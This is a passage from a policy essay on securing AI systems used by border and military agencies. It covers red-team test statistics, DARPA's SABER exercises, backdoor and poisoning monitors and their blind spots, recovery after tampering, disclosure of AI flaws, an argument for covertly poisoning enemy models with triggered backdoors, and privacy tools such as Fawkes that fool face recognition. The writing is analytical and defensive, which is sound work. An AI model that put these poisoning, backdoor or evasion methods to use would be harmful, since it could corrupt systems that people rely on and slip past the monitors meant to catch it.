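| Attacks with and without inside knowledge | An independent red team | Keep the model away from unattended gates |
| Access rights and working logs | The agency's security staff | Delay until staff fix them |
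| A rehearsed shutdown and recovery | The officers who will use the system | Refuse for any task that can't stop |

A red team attacks a system as an enemy would, but with the owner's permission. Its members shouldn't report to the manager whose project they are attacking, and neither should the official.

She should refuse a use when a failure would do serious harm before anyone could catch it and she has no good evidence about how often that failure happens. A model without training records may be acceptable for alerts that an officer compares with a photograph, but not for a passport gate that opens automatically. The right threshold also depends on the task. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023), part of a study of testing for the US Air Force, points out that a targeting system may need few false detections even if it misses more, while a surveillance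 system may need the reverse. The approval should therefore name the task, the site, the model version and the threshold, and lapse if any of them changes.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If a system fails in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

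(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 300, *p* is 0.00994, or just under 1 per cent. In general, *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is easy with stored pictures but impractical with volunteers walking through a hall. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The official also needs to know how many times the supplier ran the test. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 4.9 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the supplier makes trivial changes and repeats the 300-trial test 20 times, the chance of at least one perfect run is about 63 per cent. She should ask for the results of every run, including the abandoned ones.

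Even an honest result applies only to trials like the ones in the test. Suppose one design of glasses in a million defeats the matcher. Testers who pick 300 designs at random have a 0.03 per cent chance of trying one that does, and they will correctly estimate a failure rate below 1 per cent. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute a design that defeats it and use that design every time. The failure rate against this attacker may be close to 100 per cent, and no number of random trials would have revealed it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) applies the same reasoning to military autonomy, where a safety case based on normal conditions no longer holds once an enemy interferes.

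Evidence about deliberately chosen attacks has to come from people who try to find them. A useful red-team report states the team's skills, its access to the model, the time it spent and the defences that were running. If four specialists with access to the weights fail to break a system in six weeks, that is a good reason to think a smuggler with less skill, access and time would fail too. The result doesn't give the probability of a successful attack, and it provides much less reassurance about a foreign intelligence service. There is no good test for some attacks. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund red teams to attack leading AI companies' systems, but leaves open how those teams would test for poisoning in the first stage of training.

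### SABER's battlefield exercises

In March 2025, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, announced a programme to find out how well such attacks work in the field. DARPA's *SABER* states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier tests took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

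*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's briefing for bidders, sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, a red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the second, the red team tries to make a self-flying drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team may combine physical objects, computed patterns, hacking and radio interference, provided the attack affects the AI and doesn't simply knock out the vehicle's computer.

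The team can't succeed by fooling one camera on a machine that carries several kinds of sensor. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders to consider effects on multiple sensors. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers are told about the target, to see how much inside knowledge matters. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

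He scores the red team with

*R* = 1 / (*θP* *P* + *θT* *T* + *θC* *C*)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is the share of its normal speed that it keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and money the attack took, each rescaled from 0 to 1, and the weights *θ* add up to one. A cheap, quick attack that stops the vehicle gives a high *R*. With equal weights and *P*, *T* and *C* at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, *R* is 2.5. If the team cuts the attack's cost so that *C* falls to 0.1, *R* rises to 3.

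That is the 20 per cent gain Bastian wants by the third of the four experiments in each exercise, but the vehicle is no slower than before. An official reading SABER's results should therefore look at the three parts separately. Bastian also calls 1/*R* a proxy for security risk, but it falls as attacks improve, so a lower value means greater risk.

The programme is still at an early stage. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE Systems' award to 1 February 2026, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives its value as $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA did not appear to have published any results by late 2026. Bastian's plan separates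 classified from unclassified work, so some results may never be published. For now, officials have to rely on older and smaller field tests, such as RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep.

### The gaps in military testing

The National Academies' committee found in 2023 that existing research mostly considered attacks that need free access to the model, which ordinary protections on Air Force systems would probably prevent. But the committee also acknowledged that an attack designed on a more accessible model may transfer to the target model, as RAND found with its substitute model.

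The committee also found that standard research datasets were inadequate for simulating attacks on systems in operation, that defences built for known attacks did not work against new ones, and that nobody understood well how attacks affect people and AI working together. The last gap matters at the port because the officer on the floor is part of the system. If an attack produces 50 false alerts an hour, she may start ignoring real ones, even though the matcher's score on a test set hasn't changed.

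The committee concluded that nobody can test every possible backdoor trigger. Even a three-by-three square of colour pixels has about 10⁶⁵ possible patterns. The committee recommended building a monitor to detect falling performance, then testing the monitor by making the model fail with a simulated backdoor. An agency can do this on an isolated copy of its system. The method suits backdoors that damage performance generally. A monitor that passes the test can still miss a backdoor that hides one person, because such a backdoor won't noticeably change average performance.

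Three years later, in June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge* listed many of the same problems as research priorities. It draws on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It describes guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale training data as "likely intractable" and calls instead for ways to limit how much suspect data can influence a model. The other priorities include behaviour tests that reveal a backdoor even if nobody finds the poisoned data, "unlearning" that removes malicious examples without full retraining, and benchmarks credible enough for certification officials. Officials can check sales claims against this list, and any supplier that claims to have solved one of these problems should have to prove it.

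### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

Accuracy also falls without an attack when a model's inputs gradually diverge from the data it learned from, a change called drift. The National Academies' examples of causes include dirt on a sensor, changes in the landscape and an update to the sensor's software. An agency will wear out its staff if it treats every drop in accuracy as sabotage, but it will miss real attacks if it always blames drift.

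The port can narrow down the cause by keeping its previous model and a fixed set of recorded footage, and by regularly sending volunteers past the cameras. An unchanged model should give the same picture the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors. Any larger difference means the software or settings have changed.

| What testers find | Likely cause | First step |
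|---|---|---|
| The same model scores the same footage differently from last month | An altered file, setting or program | Check signatures and logs |
| The new model does worse than the old one on the same footage | The update: poison, poor training or a software fault | Go back to the old model and study the update |
| Both models do worse on fresh walks but not on recorded footage | The hall: dirty lenses, new lamps or a moved camera | Inspect the cameras |
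| Both models do well, but a wanted person got through | Evasion, a trigger, an edited entry or bad luck | Save the footage, check his entry and copy what he wore |

After an update, testers should check which answers changed as well as the total number correct. AI Forge calls this "diff testing". Suppose the old model recognised 950 of 1,000 test faces and the new one recognises 935. The new model missed 40 faces that the old one caught, and caught 25 that the old one missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8 per cent of the time, so the drop could easily be chance. But if 12 of the 40 new misses show people in the same kind of hat, the agency should hold the update back and investigate.

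The test footage needs protection too. The National Academies' committee warns that an enemy who can read the test data can use it to work out how to make the model fail, and one who can alter it may be able to hide a weakness. The supplier shouldn't have the footage either, because it could train the next version to do well on that footage specifically.

None of these measures will catch a patient attacker who makes poisoning look like ordinary drift. AI Forge lists telling the two apart as an unsolved problem, so the agency shouldn't wait for proof of an attack before limiting what a model it suspects may do.

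### Shutting down and recovering

Someone on every shift must have the authority to switch the system off, because an attack could otherwise continue while the authorized official is on leave. Before anyone repairs anything, staff should copy the model, settings, logs and recent footage to a separate machine. Reinstalling everything immediately would destroy the evidence of what happened and the best guide to which other systems the intruder reached.

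The fallback depends on how much work the AI was doing. At the port, officers can return to checking passports and memorise the faces of the ten most dangerous people on the watch list, though they can't memorise several thousand. The XVIII Airborne Corps would have a harder time if Maven failed, because its 20 targeting staff can't do by hand the work that once took 2,000. Its commander would have to plan for fewer targets. Units need to practise working without the AI, because a written procedure isn't enough.

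An agency can quickly go back to an earlier model if it has kept signed copies offline, but the newest copy may not be clean. If somebody planted a backdoor in March and the agency found it in September, every version since March is suspect. The safeguard that stops an intruder from reinstalling an old model will also stop the agency from restoring February's version. The supplier can solve this by signing the February model again as a new release, after a second person has approved it.

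The developer should retrain the model only once investigators know what to remove, and should start from weights that predate the poison, since a backdoor can survive further training. The retrained model is a new model, so it has to go through the acceptance tests again, with the attack that occurred added to them.

The agency then has to review decisions it made while the system was unreliable. The review period runs from the last test the system definitely passed until shutdown, so testing weekly instead of monthly can make the review much smaller. If the cameras see 5,000 faces a day, a month's review covers 150,000. Staff can run the stored footage through a clean model, which would produce about 48 alerts to check at Manchester's rate of 11 alerts for 34,400 faces. They should also review arrests and refusals of entry that began with a match.

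An agency that deletes footage after two days to protect it from thieves can review only two days of footage. If the law allows it to keep encrypted templates, it could store them until the next clean test and have another organisation hold the key. Reviewing a language model's mistakes requires links from each claim to its source, because without them nobody can find the reports that used a planted document.

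### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

Section 1512 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for all its AI. The policy must cover data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) says it must also cover prompt injection and model tampering, and include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The policy was due within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, and a report to Congress on current practices and gaps was due by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. These deadlines do not show whether the Pentagon completed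 either document on time.

Section 1513 matters more to suppliers. It requires a security framework that covers poisoned data, tampering and theft. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the Pentagon must write the framework into its contract rules once the framework is ready. Until then, Section 1513 gives contractors few new requirements. Section 1533 set deadlines of June 2026 for creating a team to oversee the assessment of AI models and June 2027 for the team's assessment framework, including testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). All three sections concern the Pentagon, so they don't bind a civilian border agency.

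Congress is considering more for 2027. In July, the House passed a bill that would create a programme to report and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme might begin to fill the nearly empty incident record, at least for people with clearance. But the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, which had not advanced beyond committee when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

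Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so a supplier and a regulator could disagree about whether a given model complies.

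High-risk uses under the act include many kinds of remote face identification, policing and border control. An amending law in 2026 delayed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security. Article 15 therefore doesn't cover a camera network that an intelligence service runs only for national security, but it would cover the same cameras if a border agency in the EU used them for immigration checks. An agency that the act doesn't cover can still copy Article 15 into its contracts, preferably adding test conditions and numerical requirements.

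### Approving quickly or waiting for better defences

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that delay also leads to deaths, because soldiers keep using slower and sometimes worse methods while they wait. At a 2026 exercise in Morocco, a US officer told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a decision had taken three minutes, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. If a force needs hours to choose a target, an enemy that decides in minutes could move its launchers long before then.

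Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* reports figures from the US Air Force's own trials. Software proposed courses of action up to 90 per cent faster than people did, and 97 per cent of the best systems' proposals were viable. People typically took 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The comparison is between the best systems and typical people, so it probably exaggerates the gap. The figures also don't show how the software would perform if an enemy had tampered with its inputs.

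The argument for waiting is that nobody has tested how large the risk is on a battlefield, and even DARPA doesn't know. An army that comes to depend on a system may also lose the people who could do the work without it.

A simple calculation helps to show where the two sides disagree. Let *b* be the benefit of using a system for a month, *q* the chance of a successful attack in that month and *h* the harm the attack would do. If the owner can add better defences later just as easily, using the system in the meantime is worthwhile whenever *b* is greater than the expected harm, *qh*, however good next year's defences may be.

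That condition often fails. An enemy can study a drone it captures this year and use what it learns against next year's model, so early use raises the later *q*. Some harms are so large that even a small *q* outweighs years of saved time, and no one has a reliable figure for *q*. But a general halt until defences improve could last indefinitely, because testers may never be able to rule out every trigger.

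Approval can be faster without being less thorough. The Senate committee's bill would standardise the security approval process across the armed forces, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. An office that accepts another service's test report for the same model and use saves months without losing any evidence. Cutting the red team's six weeks to one would save time but lose the only evidence about deliberate attacks. It is better to approve systems quickly where people can check their output and stop them, and to withhold approval for unattended gates and rapid targeting until a red team has tried to defeat the whole system where it will be used.

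## Deciding whether to disclose a weakness, keep it secret or exploit it

Suppose the port's red team designs a pair of glasses that reliably defeats the face matcher. The supplier has sold the same model to thirty governments, some friendly and some hostile. If the agency reports the flaw, all thirty can protect themselves. If it keeps the flaw secret, its country's spies may be able to use the glasses to get past a hostile state's cameras, but a smuggler who discovers the same design can use it to get past the agency's own.

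Governments have long faced this choice with ordinary software. US officials make it through the vulnerabilities equities process, and Dark Reading's *The Critical Difference Between Vulnerabilities Equities & Threat Equities* reports that the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, released documents about it in November 2017. Six months earlier, the WannaCry attack had shown the danger of keeping a flaw secret. It disrupted hospitals across Britain, spreading through a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency had reportedly kept for its own use until someone stole the attack code.

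### Why AI flaws fit software disclosure poorly

Under US policy, vendors are expected to patch flaws they learn about, as Lohn and Hoffman point out in *Securing AI* (2022). With a machine-learning model, the developer may have to retrain, and even retraining may not fix the flaw. The winning entry in one competition to harden an image classifier required extra training on more than a billion images and cut accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, it decided against spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining. Hardening a model against one attack can also expose it to another. A defence that makes tanks harder to hide may make it easier to trick the model into detecting tanks that aren't there.

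Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report on a workshop that CSET and Stanford University held in July 2022 for specialists from industry, government and universities. Participants found it hard even to define a flaw, since wearing sunglasses makes face recognition harder. They also noted that customers often adapt a shared model to their own data or keep updating it, so an attack or a fix that works on one version may fail on another.

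This seems to contradict the experiments in which attacks designed on one model also fooled others, but how well attacks transfer varies a great deal, as the very different results on PaLM 2 and Claude 2 showed. Someone who finds a flaw therefore can't assume that it affects only one supplier's products, or that it affects all of that supplier's customers. Each owner has to test for it, which usually requires a working example of the attack. Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures to include one, and consider this fairly safe because AI attacks tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. Their view is reasonable for a pattern painted on a missile launcher, but much less reassuring for a prompt injection, which anyone can copy and paste.

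The lack of a patch also weakens the case for disclosure. Let *p* be the chance that an enemy finds the flaw independently, *H* the harm it could then do to the agency's side, and *r* the share of that harm that users could prevent if warned. Disclosure is worth roughly *rpH*, and secrecy preserves a weapon worth *V*. Suppose *pH* is 30 and *V* is 10. If a patch removes 90 per cent of the harm, disclosure is worth 27, far more than secrecy. If a partial remedy removes only 20 per cent, disclosure is worth 6, and secrecy is better. Publishing the flaw would also inform new attackers, which weakens the case further.

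According to Lohn and Hoffman, the UK government doesn't disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw wouldn't make such software more secure. Applying that rule to machine learning could leave users unaware of flaws in nearly every model they own.

Lohn and Hoffman propose telling the users as well as the vendor, which can raise *r* even when no patch exists. An agency that learns about the glasses can put an officer beside its unattended gates, add a second sensor or ask travellers to take their glasses off. This argument seems right to me, since a border agency can take all of these steps within a day, whereas the vendor may need months to retrain the model.

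Sharing warnings only with friendly users would be a natural compromise, but the workshop found no trusted forum for it, and companies and agencies that had seen possible attacks had few safe ways to tell each other. Many participants opposed publishing every flaw. Disclosure practices have been slow to develop. The ordinary process for disclosing software flaws handled the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, although Cylance's quick patch probably left its model open to related attacks. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe the reporting of AI harms as largely ad hoc and propose a separate process that covers more than security flaws. HackerOne, which has a commercial interest because it sells flaw-reporting services, has joined researchers in calling for a coordinated system for general-purpose models.

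### The case for poisoning an enemy's AI

An agency could also create weaknesses in an enemy's models. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, argues that the United States should do so. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wrote it in a personal capacity.

Conti argues that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and that corrupting their training data could make their models misidentify US equipment. Poisoning the data costs much less than finding and removing the corruption. It can also work without fooling the enemy every time, because commanders who stop trusting their software may hesitate or go back to slower human methods, and those who keep using it will make more mistakes. Conti thinks recruiting an engineer inside the enemy's programme would have the best chance of success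 but carry the highest risk.

Conti's legal argument starts from Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, or attempts to influence conditions abroad without acknowledging the US role. For such action, the president must sign a finding and the government must notify Congress. Conti reads a Pentagon intelligence manual, DoDM 5240.01, as allowing defence agencies to exploit foreign military technology with proper approval, even in peacetime. Another intelligence agency could lead the operation with technical help from the Pentagon, much as several agencies cooperated on the 2011 raid against Osama bin Laden.

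Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind such operations in peacetime, but he would use three of its principles as a guide. Distinction would confine poisoning to military systems, proportionality would require planners to limit harm to civilians, and necessity would require a concrete military advantage. He suggests backdoors that activate only in clearly defined military situations.

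The legal case is strongest on who in Washington must approve the operation. It is much less developed on whether poisoning another country's systems in peacetime violates that country's sovereignty, a question a presidential finding can't settle. Conti also concedes that the manual doesn't define specific cyber techniques, so applying it to sabotage is his own inference.

### Shared data, uncertain effects and false alarms

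A bigger difficulty is that planting false pictures on the public web is cheap, but the saboteur can't choose who trains on them. A Chinese laboratory might download the pictures, but so might an ally's air force or an aid agency mapping a disaster. Conti himself calls the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. Recruiting an engineer avoids most of this spillover but is slow, dangerous and hard to scale.

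A trigger would limit accidental harm, but if the poison spread through public data, anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against every affected model, including friendly ones.

An attack that affects only the intended model could also harm civilians. If a targeting system learns to mistake US armoured vehicles for lorries, its owner may notice the error and begin firing at lorries. Conti recognises that a misidentification could lead to physical destruction, and that the enemy might blame the United States for civilian deaths. He proposes a narrowly designed trigger, but this depends on the saboteur knowing how the finished model will behave, and the saboteur usually can't test it.

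That uncertainty reduces the military value too. The Atlantic Council's study of countering military AI, based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, finds that cyberattacks on AI need prior intelligence to reach the right datasets, and that their effects are hard to assess in real time. Suppose planners believe there is a 40 per cent chance that their poison entered an enemy's drone detector and survived later training. A convoy that relied on the poison would have a 60 per cent chance of meeting a working detector. A prudent commander would still bring camouflage, decoys and jammers, so the poison would only occasionally add to the convoy's protection.

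Conti's point about trust partly answers this, because doubt can slow an enemy even when the poisoning fails. But the enemy loses trust only after it notices errors or suspects sabotage, and then it will start looking for the cause, which makes the operation hard to keep hidden.

Escalation is harder to judge. Participants in an Atlantic Council workshop considered how NATO might respond to an AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, put cyberattacks in a second group with conventional strikes and directed-energy weapons, and rejected nuclear weapons designed to destroy electronics. They concluded that using AI doesn't make an attack more escalatory, and that the target, damage and casualties matter more. The Atlantic Council's study also cites research in which cyberattacks helped to restrain crises.

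However, the scenario was an open attack in which nobody had secretly corrupted a warning system. The study's other findings give more cause for concern about such tampering. AI's speed and opacity raise the risk of accidental escalation, and victims may struggle to tell foreign interference from an ordinary failure. According to the study, image and signal classifiers are also likely to become important in early warning. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction. An officer who knew that an enemy had been tampering with his software would face a harder decision, because he could trust neither an alarm nor the absence of one.

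Using someone with direct access to poison one identified military system during a war is therefore much easier to justify than corrupting shared data in peacetime. Either operation gives a government a reason to hide the weakness being exploited, even if its own models have the same weakness.

### Fawkes, LowKey and the photographs people post

Private citizens use some of the same techniques against surveillance. Companies such as Clearview AI collect photographs from the web and let customers, including police, search them by face. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, offer a way to spoil those photographs before posting them. Their software takes a picture *x* of the user and a picture *z* of someone who looks very different, and searches for the change *δ* that minimizes

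‖*T*(*x* + *δ*) − *T*(*z*)‖, with the visible change kept below a limit *ρ*

Here *T* is the template that a face recognition model computes. The altered picture still looks like the user to a friend, but its template is close to the stranger's. A company that trains on such pictures, or stores their templates under the user's name, links that name to the wrong face. When a street camera later films the user's real face, its template matches somebody else. Unlike adversarial clothing, this method doesn't require the user to wear anything conspicuous in the street.

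Shan and colleagues reported more than 95 per cent protection, and complete success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They also reported that adding a decoy identity kept protection above 80 per cent when half of the pictures collected were unaltered. LowKey uses a similar method, but its calculation includes the steps in which software finds and aligns a face. *LowKey* (2021) is more cautious and warns that the tool doesn't work every time and that specially built systems might get round it.

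Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, built such systems. They mainly argue that once a company has copied a picture, the user can't change that copy, while the company can try every model that anyone invents afterwards. The user stays protected only if none of those models works on the picture.

They tested this on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, with one person at a time using the tools. An ordinary model misidentified protected users 55 to 77 per cent of the time, and everyone else 8 per cent of the time. They then ran other people's pictures through the public tools and trained the model to treat the altered and original versions as the same face. After this training, the model recognised protected users as easily as anyone else.

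A company could also wait for newer models. The updated version of Fawkes from April 2021 failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier, and LowKey failed against an adapted version of OpenAI's CLIP. Upgrading didn't protect people who had already used the original Fawkes. The new version fooled one model every time when used alone, but that model made errors in only 6 per cent of cases when half of a person's pictures carried the original alteration and half the new one. A single unaltered picture also greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have unaltered pictures online.

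Altered pictures may draw attention too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a detector for them with 99.8 per cent precision and recall. If their test used equal numbers of altered and ordinary pictures, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.2 per cent of the ordinary ones. At that rate, if 1,000 of a million pictures were altered, it would flag 998 altered pictures and about 2,000 ordinary ones. A company can discard every flagged picture without losing much, but police who treated each flag as a sign of something to hide would be wrong about two times in three.

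### What newer tests found

Developers have kept improving the tools. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, compute one mask that a user can add to every picture. They report that it prevented a correct first match in 85 to 88 per cent of cases, averaged over six recognition models. They found that it kept the correct person out of the top five matches in 79 to 83 per cent of cases, which is the more relevant figure if a detective looks through a list of candidates.

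Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, give a reason to doubt many such figures. They examined 13 methods and found that most studies since 2022 fed whole photographs or roughly cropped faces to the model, whereas real systems first align the face and crop it precisely. When they put the same altered pictures through a realistic process, the protection from a standard method fell from 54.8 to 24.3 per cent, while that from a method in their earlier work fell only from 92.9 to 86 per cent. The losses were much larger on three modern models that neither method had targeted, where the standard method lost 90 to 98 per cent of its protection and theirs lost 20 to 69 per cent. Including alignment when calculating the alterations, as LowKey had done in 2021, restored most of the lost protection.

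A tool can therefore beat a realistic system today, but this does not answer the argument about timing, and other papers report further problems. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) explains that image generators can clean altered photographs by adding noise and then removing it along with the protective pattern. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers rebuilt faces from the templates of Fawkes-altered pictures, and a lightweight face matcher still often accepted the results as the user.

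Few people use these tools regularly. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) blames the visible blemishes they leave in pictures and offers protective filters that resemble Instagram's. In a study of 630 people, participants found these filters more acceptable than earlier tools. The paper presents such techniques as a way to evade observation or gain time, without promising permanent protection. This aim is more defensible than Fawkes's original one.

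### Protection from abuse and help for fugitives

The case for these tools rests on how some governments use face recognition. Lagogiannis and colleagues point to police who have used it to identify and arrest political opponents, and Iran has used it to find women without headscarves. People targeted this way can't wait for their government to pass a privacy law. Even a few months of protection might let someone attend a protest and leave the country.

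As with the glasses in Comiter's example, the argument against them is that kidnappers can use the software too. An altered profile picture could defeat a detective's search of web photographs even if he had a warrant and a judge supervised the search.

Altered photographs probably do little for a fugitive whom police have already photographed in custody, because he can't alter that picture. A careful criminal can also avoid posting pictures at all. Ordinary users are the most likely to rely on the tools, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that these users will post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. The researchers conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition instead. Their conclusion is persuasive where courts and parliaments can restrain the police, but such laws offer little protection to people threatened by their own government.

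Disguises worn in front of a camera raise the harder moral question, because they can work even when the agency matches faces against custody photographs. The wearer also has the advantage of choosing a disguise after the agency has installed its model.

### Faces, number plates and the law

The law in England and Wales treats faces and number plates differently. Covering one's face in public is generally legal, but under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a senior officer can authorise police in an area to order people to remove items worn mainly to conceal their identity. Refusing is an offence. People can also be penalised without such an order. During a 2019 face recognition trial in Romford, east London, police stopped a man who had covered his face near the cameras and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

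Drivers have much less freedom. British regulations from 2001 forbid treating a number plate in any way that makes it harder to read or photograph, so a coating designed to defeat plate readers is illegal even if the driver only wants privacy. The difference makes sense, because the state requires plates in order to identify vehicles.

It is unclear whether the main US federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers attacks on AI. Musser and colleagues explain that many of its provisions require unauthorised access to a computer, which someone wearing patterned glasses to fool a face matcher doesn't need. Another provision bans unauthorised damage, defined broadly enough that it might cover some attacks. The workshop advised against a new law for now, partly because it might criminalise too much; a ban on every attempt to confuse a face matcher, for example, could also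 cover wearing sunglasses.
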